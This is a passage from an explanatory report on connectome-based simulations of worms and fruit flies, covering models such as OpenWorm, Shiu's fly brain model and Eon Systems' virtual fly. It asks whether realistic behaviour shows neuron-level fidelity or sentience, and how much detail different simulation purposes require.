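The four models also lack most of what makes the real worm a candidate for further research on sentience. A living worm learns to avoid smells and temperatures that it has come to associate with harm. It sleeps, and it switches between roaming widely and staying put to feed. None of the models learns from experience or has an internal state like hunger. BAAIWorm would head for food in the same way however long it had gone without any. The models have nothing that plays the role of tyramine, so they couldn't reproduce the way a hungry worm takes more risks to reach food.

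Harm avoidance is missing even where the relevant neurons are present. OpenWorm's network includes ASH, which detects the fructose barrier, and PVD, which real worms need for much of their response to heat. In the default version, these neurons differ from the others only in their names and connections. They have the same channels as every other neuron and receive no input from the simulated body. A modeller could inject current into ASH and see whether the neurons that make the worm back away respond, but the result would depend on synapse strengths that nobody has measured.

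OpenWorm intends to fix several of these problems. Its roadmap set a target of September 2026 for replacing the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes, using gene activity to estimate which channels each class has. OpenWorm considers this step scientifically risky because the method can draw on suitable measurements from only about 20 neurons. Even if it worked, the model still could not learn, because different channels would not by themselves let its connections change with experience.

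The next milestone, planned for December 2026, is titled "The Worm Can Feel and Modulate". "Feel" means that pressure on the simulated skin would activate touch neurons, so a tap could make the worm back away. "Modulate" refers to adding the neuropeptides. With both, a tap could in principle leave the network in a state that outlasts the touch and changes how the worm reacts to the next one, as electric shocks and other unpleasant stimuli do in real worms.

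## Fruit fly brain models built from wiring diagrams

A fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as *C. elegans*, and its wiring diagram, like the worm's, does not show how strong the synapses are. Even so, a very simple model of the fly's brain has made good predictions about living flies. In 2026 people connected models of this kind to a simulated body, a walking machine and several video games, and some onlookers worried that the games were torturing the fly.

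### How the wiring diagram becomes a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, started from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female fly's brain. Their model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, a point neuron whose voltage drifts back to a resting level when its input stops. The voltage v of neuron i changes at the rate

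dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest))/T

V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and T is 20 milliseconds, which sets how slowly the voltage responds. The input from other neurons, gᵢ, fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds:

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ/τ

If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds. Each time neuron j fires, it changes the input to neuron i, after a short delay, by

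wⱼᵢ = ±nⱼᵢ × 0.275 millivolts

Here nⱼᵢ is the number of synapses from j to i. The sign is positive if neuron j excites other neurons and negative if it inhibits them. The team took the signs from earlier software predictions of which chemical each synapse releases.

All the neurons share the same constants, and the modellers took all but one from earlier work. They set the remaining constant, the strength of a single synapse, to 0.275 so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would make a feeding motor neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

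Suppose neuron A has 100 excitatory synapses onto a resting neuron B. One spike from A adds 27.5 millivolts to B's input, but the input fades faster than the voltage can respond, so B's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. B needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. If a second neuron like A fires at the same moment, the rise is about 8.7 millivolts, and B fires. If an inhibitory neuron with 100 synapses onto B also fires at that moment, the rise is again about 4.3 millivolts, and B does not fire.

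### From a taste of sugar to a feeding movement

Shiu and colleagues simulated a taste of sugar by activating the sugar-sensing neurons at the tip of the fly's proboscis, its extendable mouthpart. The signal passes through neurons in the feeding region of the brain to a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The number of neurons in the model that respond rises from 45 when the sugar neurons fire 10 times a second to 455 when they fire 200 times a second. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons at the same time suppresses MN9.

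This result depends on the wiring. The sugar signal activated MN9 in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only one of 100 when the team randomly shuffled them. OpenWorm's Lego robot never had a control like this.

Shiu and colleagues could compare 164 of the model's predictions with experiments in living flies, and 91 percent were correct. That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because many of the predictions came from a test in which most cell types had no effect. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 of them did, as did four of the other 95. Predicting "no" for every type would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87 percent. Without this test, the model's accuracy was 84 percent.

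Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracted flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and the team confirmed this by activating them in real flies.

Real flies need a cell type called Usnea to start feeding on sugar, but silencing those cells in the model made no difference. A further experiment suggested that Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. The model also lacks gap junctions and hunger, although hunger changes how strongly a real fly's sugar-sensing neurons respond. It treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory signals. The model's neurons are all silent until the modeller stimulates some of them, whereas many neurons in a living brain are active all the time.

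### Eon Systems' "uploaded" fly

Shiu went on to work for Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate brains. In March, its chief executive announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that the company had produced "a real uploaded animal". A video showed a virtual fly following taste cues towards slices of banana, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the company had connected Shiu's brain model to the NeuroMechFly body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few chosen neurons, and uses it to select or adjust the body's movements.

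| Behaviour | What stimulates the brain model | What the program reads from it | What other code supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and turning | Taste cues | Three types of neuron, for speed and steering | All the leg movements |
| Grooming | Virtual dust on the antennae | Neurons that trigger antennal grooming | The movements of the forelegs |
| Feeding | Sugar on the legs or proboscis | MN9 | The feeding movement |
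| Escape | Signs of an approaching object | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

The controllers that moved the legs had learned to imitate real flies. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. The video also showed activity in a separate model of the fly's visual system, which the company calls "decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Eon's model included none of them. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could have replaced the brain model without changing the video much. The script would make the fly groom if it was dusty, feed if it touched sugar, and otherwise walk forwards.

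The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga made a similar criticism in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly, much as a controller built around a worm's wiring diagram had done. Shiu told the magazine that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Even people who favour brain emulation objected to the announcement. Carboncopies called for the field to agree on definitions and criteria for success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*.

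Andregg also said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy". A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour couldn't work out what this meant. The same number appears in Shiu's study as the share of predictions that held. If Andregg took the figure from there, it applies to a brain model without a body and doesn't measure how accurately the fly in the video behaved.

The virtual fly can't learn or form long-term memories because its connections never change. Eon acknowledges that internal states such as hunger and arousal are largely missing.

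Andregg nevertheless takes seriously the possibility that the fly has experiences, and has promised it "a rich environment, not just a test box". Few developers have made such a promise, but it is hard to see how a richer environment would benefit this fly. The direct effect of any event on a model neuron fades within a fraction of a second. Unless loops in the network kept some activity going, the fly would respond to its hundredth slice of banana exactly as it did to its first.

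### The male connectome and the video games

Eon's model had no nerve cord because FlyWire maps only the brain. Modellers already had wiring diagrams of the cord, but those came from other flies. On 3 September 2026, Janelia, Google and their collaborators published a connectome of a single fly's brain and nerve cord in the journal *Cell*. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* calls it the first finished connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. It includes the optic lobes and has about 166,700 neurons. *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (Gil, 2026) puts the number of synaptic connections at 125 million.

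Simulating the fly's nerve cord can supply a rhythm for movement, which is one of the things Eon had to add from outside its neural model. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, built models of the nerve cord from its wiring and stimulated the neurons that carry commands from the brain. One command neuron was especially effective at producing rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons. By pruning the network, the team found a circuit of three neurons that could generate the rhythm. OpenWorm's worm, like Eon's fly, depended on a rhythm from outside the neural model.

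Hobbyists began using the new connectome within days. According to 虎嗅网's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), the trend began on 5 September, when Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a fly in the building game Minecraft. Events in the game stimulated the model brain, and its activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed or looked for food. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet* (Ferreira, 2026) lists other versions that played the shooter Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber, parked cars, traded bitcoin and cut doner kebabs.

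*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes one of the more elaborate projects, in which a model of a fly's whole nervous system controls a small walking machine. A program analyses webcam images and stimulates the model's motion-detecting neurons. The activity of the leg motor neurons sets the speed of the machine's left and right motors, and motion sensors on the machine feed back into the model's senses of balance and leg position. The model runs almost one and a half times faster than real time on a gaming graphics card.

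### Mineault's criticism

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he concluded that most of them lack a full loop in which what the fly senses determines how it moves.

The Beat Saber fly's developer said it was overtrained on a single song and couldn't play others. The fly made little use of what it saw, so it had in effect memorised the song. In other projects, developers trained a flexible program to interpret the connectome's activity, or used training to adjust the connectome itself. A flexible program could probably have learned the task from some other network, so we can learn little about the fly's wiring from its success. According to Mineault, getting a full loop working with the connectome intact is an unsolved research problem.

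Mineault also responds to people uneasy about the demonstrations, including a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. He writes that nobody has uploaded a fly, that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", and that there is no "Torment Nexus" for flies. "Torment Nexus" comes from an internet joke about companies that build an invention a science fiction writer had warned against.

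Injuries in the Doom version stimulate two dopamine neurons of a type called PPL101, according to its developer, Alex Wormuth, who is quoted in PCWPlus' *A Google lemodellezte egy gyümölcslégy agyát, és tudjátok, mit csinál most?* In living flies, neurons of this type help the animal learn to avoid odours paired with electric shock. Someone might worry about this project because, of the hobby projects, it comes closest to giving the simulated fly a punishment signal that a real fly's brain would use.

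In a model with Shiu's rules, a dopamine neuron excites the neurons it connects to but doesn't change any connections, so the fly learns nothing from being shot, and the signal soon fades. A developer could add a rule that lets dopamine alter the connections, and the fly might then learn to avoid whatever came before an injury. The signal would then work more like punishment, though the fly wouldn't necessarily feel it.

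### Janelia's model of the body and nerve cord

In November 2026, Mason McGill and his colleagues at Janelia presented a more ambitious model at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that they had reconstructed a fly's body from high-resolution images and connected it to the wiring of the nerve cord. They matched each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that make it contract, and connected thousands of bristles and other sense organs to the neurons that carry their signals.

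When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern like the one seen in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the fly walked forwards made it turn. These results are better evidence that the model works like a fly than realistic walking would be, because many different controllers can produce realistic walking.

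The team has not yet released the model, which uses machine learning as well as the connectome. Members of the same group built an earlier model of the fly's visual system that left out neuromodulation, glial cells and electrical synapses, as Machine Learning for Science (2024) acknowledged.

For sentience, the sensory connections may matter more than the muscles. In a real fly, signals from an injured leg reach the brain through the nerve cord. Shiu's brain model had no cord to carry them, but a model that also had a cord and a body with sense organs could carry them along a similar route. The published demonstrations of McGill's model concern walking and turning, so they don't show how the model would respond to an injury.

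### Whether any of these flies could feel

The behaviour of Eon's fly and the Beat Saber fly provides almost no evidence of sentience, since a short script or a memorised song could have produced it. But this doesn't count against sentience either. Eon's brain model would go through the same activity if the program sent it the same inputs and never moved the body. If that activity involved any experience, it would still do so when other code moved the legs, just as a paralysed person can still be in pain.

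Even a strong signal for the taste of sugar activates fewer than 0.4 percent of the neurons in the brain model. By the reasoning that Zalucki and colleagues applied to the worm, any experience of the sugar would have to arise in those few hundred cells.

These models also lack much of what led Birch to count adult flies as sentience candidates. Because their connections don't change, they can't learn to link two events separated by a gap in time, which real flies can do. They do contain the wiring of the central complex, which Barron and Klein think produces experience in insects. But Barron and Klein's argument depends on what the structure does, so having the right neurons wouldn't be enough for a model to have experience.

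Researchers could test part of this by checking whether a simulation reproduces the activity of the fly's compass, a ring of neurons in the central complex. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model has done so. Preserving Hope asked whether Eon's fly showed the same activity, and Eon's technical account doesn't report any. Finding it would slightly strengthen the case for sentience, at least for someone who accepts Barron and Klein's view, but the compass is only a small part of the integrated model they describe.

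Mineault's technical criticisms give good reason to believe that nobody has uploaded a fly. To conclude that virtual fly brains are not conscious, he also needs a premise about what consciousness requires.

One possible premise is that consciousness requires a full loop from sensation to movement. This would rule out the Beat Saber fly, but not obviously the walking machine, whose movements affect what its model brain senses next. Dreaming is a problem for this premise, because dreamers have experiences while largely cut off from their surroundings.

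Another possible premise is that consciousness requires learning, neuromodulation or constant background activity. That would rule out consciousness in any model that follows Shiu's rules, but the premise needs an argument, since a feature can be important to a real fly's brain without being necessary for experience. Mineault could also hold that only living neurons can be conscious, or that real flies feel nothing. On either view, even a perfect emulation of a fly would feel nothing, so the technical faults of the demonstrations would be irrelevant.

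The weaker claim that these models are very unlikely to be conscious is much easier to defend. Even if we are unsure which features matter for consciousness, the models lack most of the plausible ones.

People who think the flies can suffer also need further premises. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trym Braathen reasoned that Eon had fully copied a fly's brain, so the copy should in theory feel pleasure and pain. This assumes that real flies feel, that a computer could too, and that the copy includes whatever produces the feeling. After reading Eon's own account, Braathen became much less confident, because the model didn't seem to be a full copy.

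These models may soon have some of the features they lack. Mineault writes that people are already experimenting with more realistic learning and behaviour in them. Once one of those projects succeeds, he would have to reconsider his denial that the models are conscious if his reason is that they can't learn, but not if his reason is that they aren't made of living cells.

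## Whether accurate behaviour requires neuron-level detail

Someone watching a simulated fly walk, groom and eat can't tell how much of this behaviour comes from its model neurons. Three claims about neuron-level detail are easy to confuse. Such detail might be *sufficient* for accurate behaviour, so that a model with the right neurons and connections would act like the animal. It might be *necessary*, so that no coarser model could do so. Or accurate behaviour might be *evidence* of it, so that a model that acts like the animal probably has similar circuits.

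The worm models are evidence that neuron-level detail isn't enough for accurate behaviour, at least with the details biologists can measure today. OpenWorm's default network has all 302 neurons but crawls only when the modellers supply a rhythm. A model whose neurons and synapses all had the right properties might do much better, but nobody can build one yet. Flybody is evidence that simple movements don't require neuron-level detail, because its trained controller closely follows the flight paths of real flies without copying any of their neurons. It is less clear whether a coarse model could produce an animal's whole range of behaviour. The claim about evidence matters to anyone judging a finished simulation from the outside. In 2026, a team of neuroscientists built a deliberately absurd animal to challenge that claim.

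### The digital sphinx

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, gave a simulated fruit fly the nervous system of a worm. Their model has three parts:

1. The fly's body has 148 sensors, which measure the angles of its legs and body and how quickly these change. A fixed, random mixture of the readings stimulates the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a neuron that detects smells in a real worm might respond to a bending knee.
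2. The worm's 302 neurons pass signals to one another. The team set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses, and its sign from the chemical the sending neuron releases.
3. An artificial neural network called the decoder converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the 42 motors in the fly's legs.

Reinforcement learning adjusted only the decoder, until the legs moved like those of recorded flies. The finished model walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call the model "biologically meaningless".

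The decoder was responsible for the walking. As the legs step, the activity of the worm neurons rises and falls with the sensor readings. This activity contains enough information about the legs for the decoder to learn which forces should come next. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told The Transmitter that deep learning can work with even a network of 300 neurons. Brunton's team argues that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well. Engineers already use random networks this way in reservoir computing, where they leave the network fixed and train only the part that reads its activity.

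The team did not run that comparison, and the reviewers wanted to see it. *eLife* published the study in August and rated it as valuable, with solid evidence for its basic claim. One reviewer asked the team to shuffle the worm's connections, or to replace them with a random network or a simpler system. Another pointed out that worms also crawl rhythmically, so the decoder may have used circuits that produce rhythms. A third asked whether the method would work as well for behaviour such as visual navigation, and how the team would have recognised a meaningless model if it had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's.

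These criticisms do not change the main result, which is that the model walked without a fly's circuits. Testing a shuffled network would show only whether the worm's wiring helped.

Realistic behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what is inside a trained model. Suppose a model with the right circuits has a 90 percent chance of walking realistically, and a model trained around the wrong circuits has an 80 percent chance. Someone who began 10 percent confident that a model had the right circuits should be only about 11 percent confident after seeing it walk realistically. The evidence would be stronger if models trained around the wrong circuits rarely walked realistically.

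### Comparing real wiring with shuffled wiring

Other researchers have compared real and shuffled wiring using fly connectomes. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network wired like a fly's brain to control the flybody model. They gave the same training to three alternatives, including a shuffled network in which each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but connected to different neurons.

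| Controller | Angle error, walking straight at 2 cm per second | Angle error in the sharpest turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome | 5.0° | 8.3° |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.8° | 13.6° |
| Ordinary artificial network | 6.8° | 13.9° |
| Random connections | 12.1° | 125.4° |

The real wiring gave the best control, especially in sharp turns. But the shuffled and ordinary networks could also make the simulated animal walk, and all four controllers were first trained to copy another controller, which was an ordinary artificial network.

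Even an advantage like this can come from an unfair comparison. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect the direction of a moving edge. A network with the real wiring seemed to learn faster than one with random wiring when both started from settings that earlier training had adapted to the real wiring. When both started from scratch, the advantage disappeared, and a network with a shuffled connectome did just as well. However, the test covered only ten training steps, and the shuffling left at least two-thirds of the connections in place.

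Wiring matters much more when nobody trains the model. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 172,433 point neurons built from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, with the same constants as Shiu's brain model. The team connected it to the NeuroMechFly body by two fixed rules, one for the senses and one for the legs, and placed it in arenas with walls and sources of odour. The simulated flies reached 95 percent of the sources, compared with 18 percent with shuffled wiring and about 7 percent for a random walk at the same speed. When the team replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2 percent.

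Here the behaviour is some evidence about the wiring, because no training could make up for the wrong connections, but it doesn't show that the neurons produced the whole behaviour. The researchers' rule turned the activity of chosen neurons into steps and turns, and a shuffled network may fail partly because those neurons no longer receive the signals the rule was designed to use.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

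Different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour, even without training. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, and the classic demonstration comes from a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the lobster's stomach.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced the circuit to seven synapses and three model neurons, which fire in bursts one after another. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, then simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

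About 4 million circuits, or 20 percent, produced bursts in the right order. The team then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the total, every feature fell within the normal range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested. The seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters. Circuits with identical synapses could also produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed.

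A normal rhythm therefore reveals little about the strength of most synapses. Goaillard et al. (2009) cite experiments in which real neurons of the same type also differed several-fold in their membrane currents and synaptic strengths. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulated circuits is a suitable way to find out how much real circuits vary.

All the successful circuits are still neuron-level models, with the same three kinds of neuron and no synapses beyond the original seven. They show that modellers don't have to get every value right, but they don't show that they can leave out the neurons.

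Prinz and colleagues also suggest a way to narrow the possibilities. Chemicals that modulate the real circuit make it produce many other rhythms, and a model might have to reproduce those too. Some model circuits that are indistinguishable under normal conditions would probably fail this test, but those that passed could still differ from one another.

### How far a connectome constrains activity

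A connectome doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much this matters. They used one artificial network, the "teacher", as a stand-in for a brain. A second network, the "student", had the same connections but not the teacher's settings for individual neurons. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether the others matched too.

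Recordings from a small number of neurons were enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance. The number needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. Without the connectome, the predictions failed. Two of the teacher networks (the simulated networks whose activity was being predicted) used wiring from real fly circuits, one that controls movement in larvae and one that tracks the direction an adult is facing.

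Knowing what task a network performs tells us less about its activity than recording its neurons does. In the talk *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran reports that a connectome often isn't enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a specific task. A model could therefore have a fly's exact wiring and behave like the fly, yet have different neural activity.

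These experiments made the problem easier than it would be with a real brain, because the teacher was the same kind of model as the student. Some evidence comes from real neurons in the fly's visual system. According to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, accurate predictions required both detailed wiring and training on a task. With the full wiring but random settings for neurons and synapses, the model correctly predicted the contrast preferences of different cell types, but predicted their preferred directions of motion poorly. Models that included only the wiring between cell *types* predicted activity poorly even after training.

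### Two simulated worms and a third shock

An invented example shows how a coarse and a fine model can give the same results for every recording and still differ. Suppose researchers have filmed worms receiving electric shocks, always at least 20 minutes apart. After each shock a worm speeds up from 0.1 to 0.25 millimetres per second, then gradually slows down.

The fine model includes a neuron whose activity, s, rises by 1 at each shock and then decays by a factor of e (about 2.7) every two minutes. The worm's speed is 0.1 + 0.15s. The coarse model has no neurons and stores only the time t, in minutes, since the last shock. It sets the speed to 0.1 + 0.15e^(−t/2).

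After a single shock the two formulas are identical. After 20 minutes, s has fallen to about 0.00005, so the next shock also produces the same speed in both models, to within any measurement error. If three shocks are given 30 seconds apart, their effects add up in the fine model, and just after the third shock s is 1 + 0.78 + 0.61 = 2.39. The coarse model counts time only from the most recent shock, so the earlier ones make no difference.

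| Test | Speed in the fine model (mm/s) | Speed in the coarse model (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Just after one shock | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two minutes after one shock | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Just after a third shock, with 20-minute gaps | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Just after a third shock, with 30-second gaps | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Just after one shock, with the neuron destroyed | 0.10 | No prediction |

Researchers could not distinguish the models using film from the original experiment, however much of it they had. The missing feature could also matter for the worm's welfare, because a state that builds up with repeated harm is closer to what researchers look for in an emotion than a response that starts over each time.

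The coarse model's failure doesn't prove that it needs neurons. A programmer who saw the new result could replace the clock with a running total and match the fine model on all four tests that use only shocks. But to predict what happens when an experimenter destroys the neuron, the programmer would have to add something that corresponds to that neuron.

### Injury, drugs and other disturbances

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues ran a more realistic version of this test in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They simulated two circuits, each with two 250-neuron areas, A and B. In one circuit, signals travelled only from A to B, while in the other they also travelled back. The team tuned the circuits so that each neuron's average activity was almost the same in both. Switching B on or off reveals the difference, because it can affect A only in the circuit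 with feedback.

The team then fitted artificial networks to recordings of the undisturbed circuits. A generic network matched new undisturbed recordings slightly better than a network with biological constraints did. But when predicting how switching B on or off would change A's response rate, the generic network was wrong by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained network. The team also fitted both kinds of network to recordings from mice that had learned to lick after a touch on a whisker. When predicting how switching off a brain area would change the mice's licking, the generic network was wrong by an average of 21 percentage points and the constrained one by 16.

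A better match in familiar conditions therefore went with worse predictions in new ones. The two biological details that mattered most were that each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, and that inhibitory neurons connect only within their own area. Making the model neurons spike, by contrast, brought no significant improvement. Sourmpis and colleagues think the useful details were the ones involved in the disturbance itself, since their method of switching off an area acts on particular types of neuron.

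The same reasoning applies to brain injuries. When Minnick and colleagues disabled the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain involved in smell and learning, their simulated flies found only 11 percent of the odour sources. Nobody could run this experiment on flybody, because no part of its controller corresponds to the mushroom body.

Simulating the effects of drugs may require detail about receptors rather than individual neurons. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, review models that replace large populations of neurons with a few averages but still represent how quickly different receptors act. By changing the receptor settings, researchers can shift a simulated human brain from activity like wakefulness to activity like anaesthesia. Shiu's fly model simulates individual neurons but doesn't distinguish between types of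 receptor, so it has no setting for a drug that acts on only one type, and the coarser models are better suited to studying such drugs. Bossard and colleagues warn, however, that matching a whole-brain signal doesn't identify a unique molecular cause.

Correct behaviour in many demanding situations would be better evidence about a simulated animal's internal workings than realistic walking. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on tasks such as remembering a signal or keeping track of a position. Networks that performed equally well in training could respond differently to new inputs, such as trials twice as long. On harder versions of the tasks, the networks became more alike in their activity and their responses to longer trials, but less alike in their connection strengths.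 Difficult behaviour may therefore be better evidence of how a network's activity unfolds than of how it is wired.

### A lifetime of learning

Testing whether a simulated fly can learn can expose faults that a simpler test, such as whether it approaches a smell, might miss. In Minnick's network as first built, any odour activated about 68 percent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body neurons that represent smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in real flies. Two unrelated odours also activated nearly the same pattern of cells. When the team weakened the synapses involved in responding to one odour, as dopamine does when a fly learns to avoid a smell, the response to the other odour fell by about the same amount. The learning became mostly specific to one odour only after the team reduced the output of one class of neuron to 15 percent of its original strength.

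Researchers do not yet know how many corrections of this kind an accurate model would need, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle the question. They propose collecting data on wiring, molecules and neural activity from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details an accurate model needs. Lifelong accuracy will be especially hard to check because, in every species they surveyed, recordings of neural activity are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life.

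The answer also depends on what "accurate" means. If a model has to predict how one particular fly will behave after weeks of learning, small errors could accumulate, because each one changes what the simulated fly encounters next. If the model only has to behave as a real fly plausibly might, many of those errors wouldn't matter, because real flies differ from one another. A coarse model might then produce a believable life from start to finish, even if it couldn't predict any actual fly's life.

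## How much detail a simulator's purpose calls for

Whether a coarse model could reproduce a fly's whole life matters in practice only if someone wants a model that does so. Most people who simulate animals want much less, such as an estimate of next year's fish stocks or a deer that looks right from a distance. Their purpose determines which details are worth including, and so how likely they are to build a simulated animal that could feel something.

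| Purpose | What has to come out right | Level that is usually enough |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a population | Births, deaths and movements | Population equations or rule-based agents |
| Studying how behaviour evolves | Which inherited behaviours spread | Rule-based agents, or bodies with evolved controllers |
| Testing a drug or toxin | The effect on whatever the chemical acts on | Anything from equations to biophysical models |
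| Understanding a neural circuit | The causes of its activity | Connectome-based point neurons or biophysical models |
| Furnishing a virtual world | What a visitor notices | Rule-based agents, or bodies with trained controllers |

### Forecasting populations

A manager who wants to know how many trout a river can support may need only an equation. Simulating individual fish becomes worthwhile when the answer depends on differences between them, for instance if large trout push small ones out of the best feeding spots. The manager then has to decide how much detail to include in each simulated fish.

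Ecologists often decide how much detail a model needs by pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) set out as a general framework in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*. The modeller lists several patterns observed in the real system, preferably at different scales, such as how single fish move and how the population grows. The first version of the model includes only the detail needed for those patterns to be able to appear. The modeller compares alternative versions, rejects any that can't reproduce all the patterns at once, and adds more detail only if every version fails.

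Testing a model against several patterns helps because a wrong model can easily match one. Suppose a wrong model has a 30 percent chance of matching any single pattern by luck. If the patterns are independent, its chance of matching all five of a set of five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent.

In 2002 Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey used six patterns to choose between three rules for where simulated trout should feed. One rule maximised a fish's growth, and another minimised its immediate risk of death. Only the third reproduced all six patterns. It combined a fish's chance of surviving both predators and starvation over the coming weeks with its progress towards breeding size. These trout have more internal detail than the sheep in *Wolf Sheep Predation Simple*, since a starving trout will accept more danger to feed. But they have no neurons, because none of the six patterns required any.

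Adding more detail than the patterns require can make forecasts worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *From known to unknown unknowns through pattern-oriented modelling* that each new part of a model brings new parameters, which the available data often can't determine. Modellers who want a close likeness sometimes fill such gaps by feeding recorded behaviour straight into the model. The model may then be unable to produce behaviour that nobody has observed, which is a serious fault if it is meant to predict how animals will respond to a new threat.

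A correct prediction that the modellers weren't aiming for is a better sign of realism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a beech forest model in which neighbouring canopy trees differed in age by an average of 60 years. Surveys from decades earlier confirmed the figure.

Pattern-oriented modelling can also produce detailed simulated animals. If the list of patterns included recordings from a trout's brain, the same procedure could lead to a model with neurons, but forecasters have little reason to include them.

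### Studying evolution

Evolution takes many generations, so biologists who simulate it need many simulated animals that each take little computation. To find out when alarm calls spread, they can give each animal an inherited number that sets how readily it calls, and let predation determine which animals live to breed.

That model can't produce any behaviour its programmer didn't think of. Researchers who want more open-ended evolution let selection shape a whole controller. In Larry Yaeger's 1994 program PolyWorld, creatures inherit genes that specify a neural network, whose connections then change with experience. The creatures see, eat, fight and mate. Like flybody, they belong roughly at the level of trained controllers, though evolution does much of the training.

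### Testing drugs and toxins

How detailed a simulation must be to test a chemical depends on what the chemical acts on and what the tester wants to know. Pyrethroid insecticides kill insects by holding open the sodium channels in their nerve cells. To predict the insecticide's effect from its action on these channels, a modeller needs a biophysical model, because point neurons like those in Shiu's simulated fly brain have no sodium channels. A regulator who wants to know how spraying will affect next year's bee population could instead measure the death rate in a laboratory and put it into a population equation.

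Zanichelli and colleagues report that some clinicians hope brain emulations will let them test neurological and psychiatric treatments faster and more cheaply than in living subjects. A model of one brain region might be enough for many of these tests. Painkillers are harder to test this way because, while a partial model could show whether a drug blocks injury signals, some drugs leave the signals largely intact and make the pain less distressing. To predict that effect by simulating its causes, a model would have to include the processes that make pain distressing, which are also the most likely to make the test bad for the simulated animal.

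### Understanding neural circuits

Neuroscientists who want to understand how a circuit works need a simulation that reproduces its internal causes, not just its outputs. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) argues for models built from maps of a brain's molecules as well as its wiring. It proposes *C. elegans* as the first test, partly to learn how a cell's molecular make-up produces its electrical behaviour.

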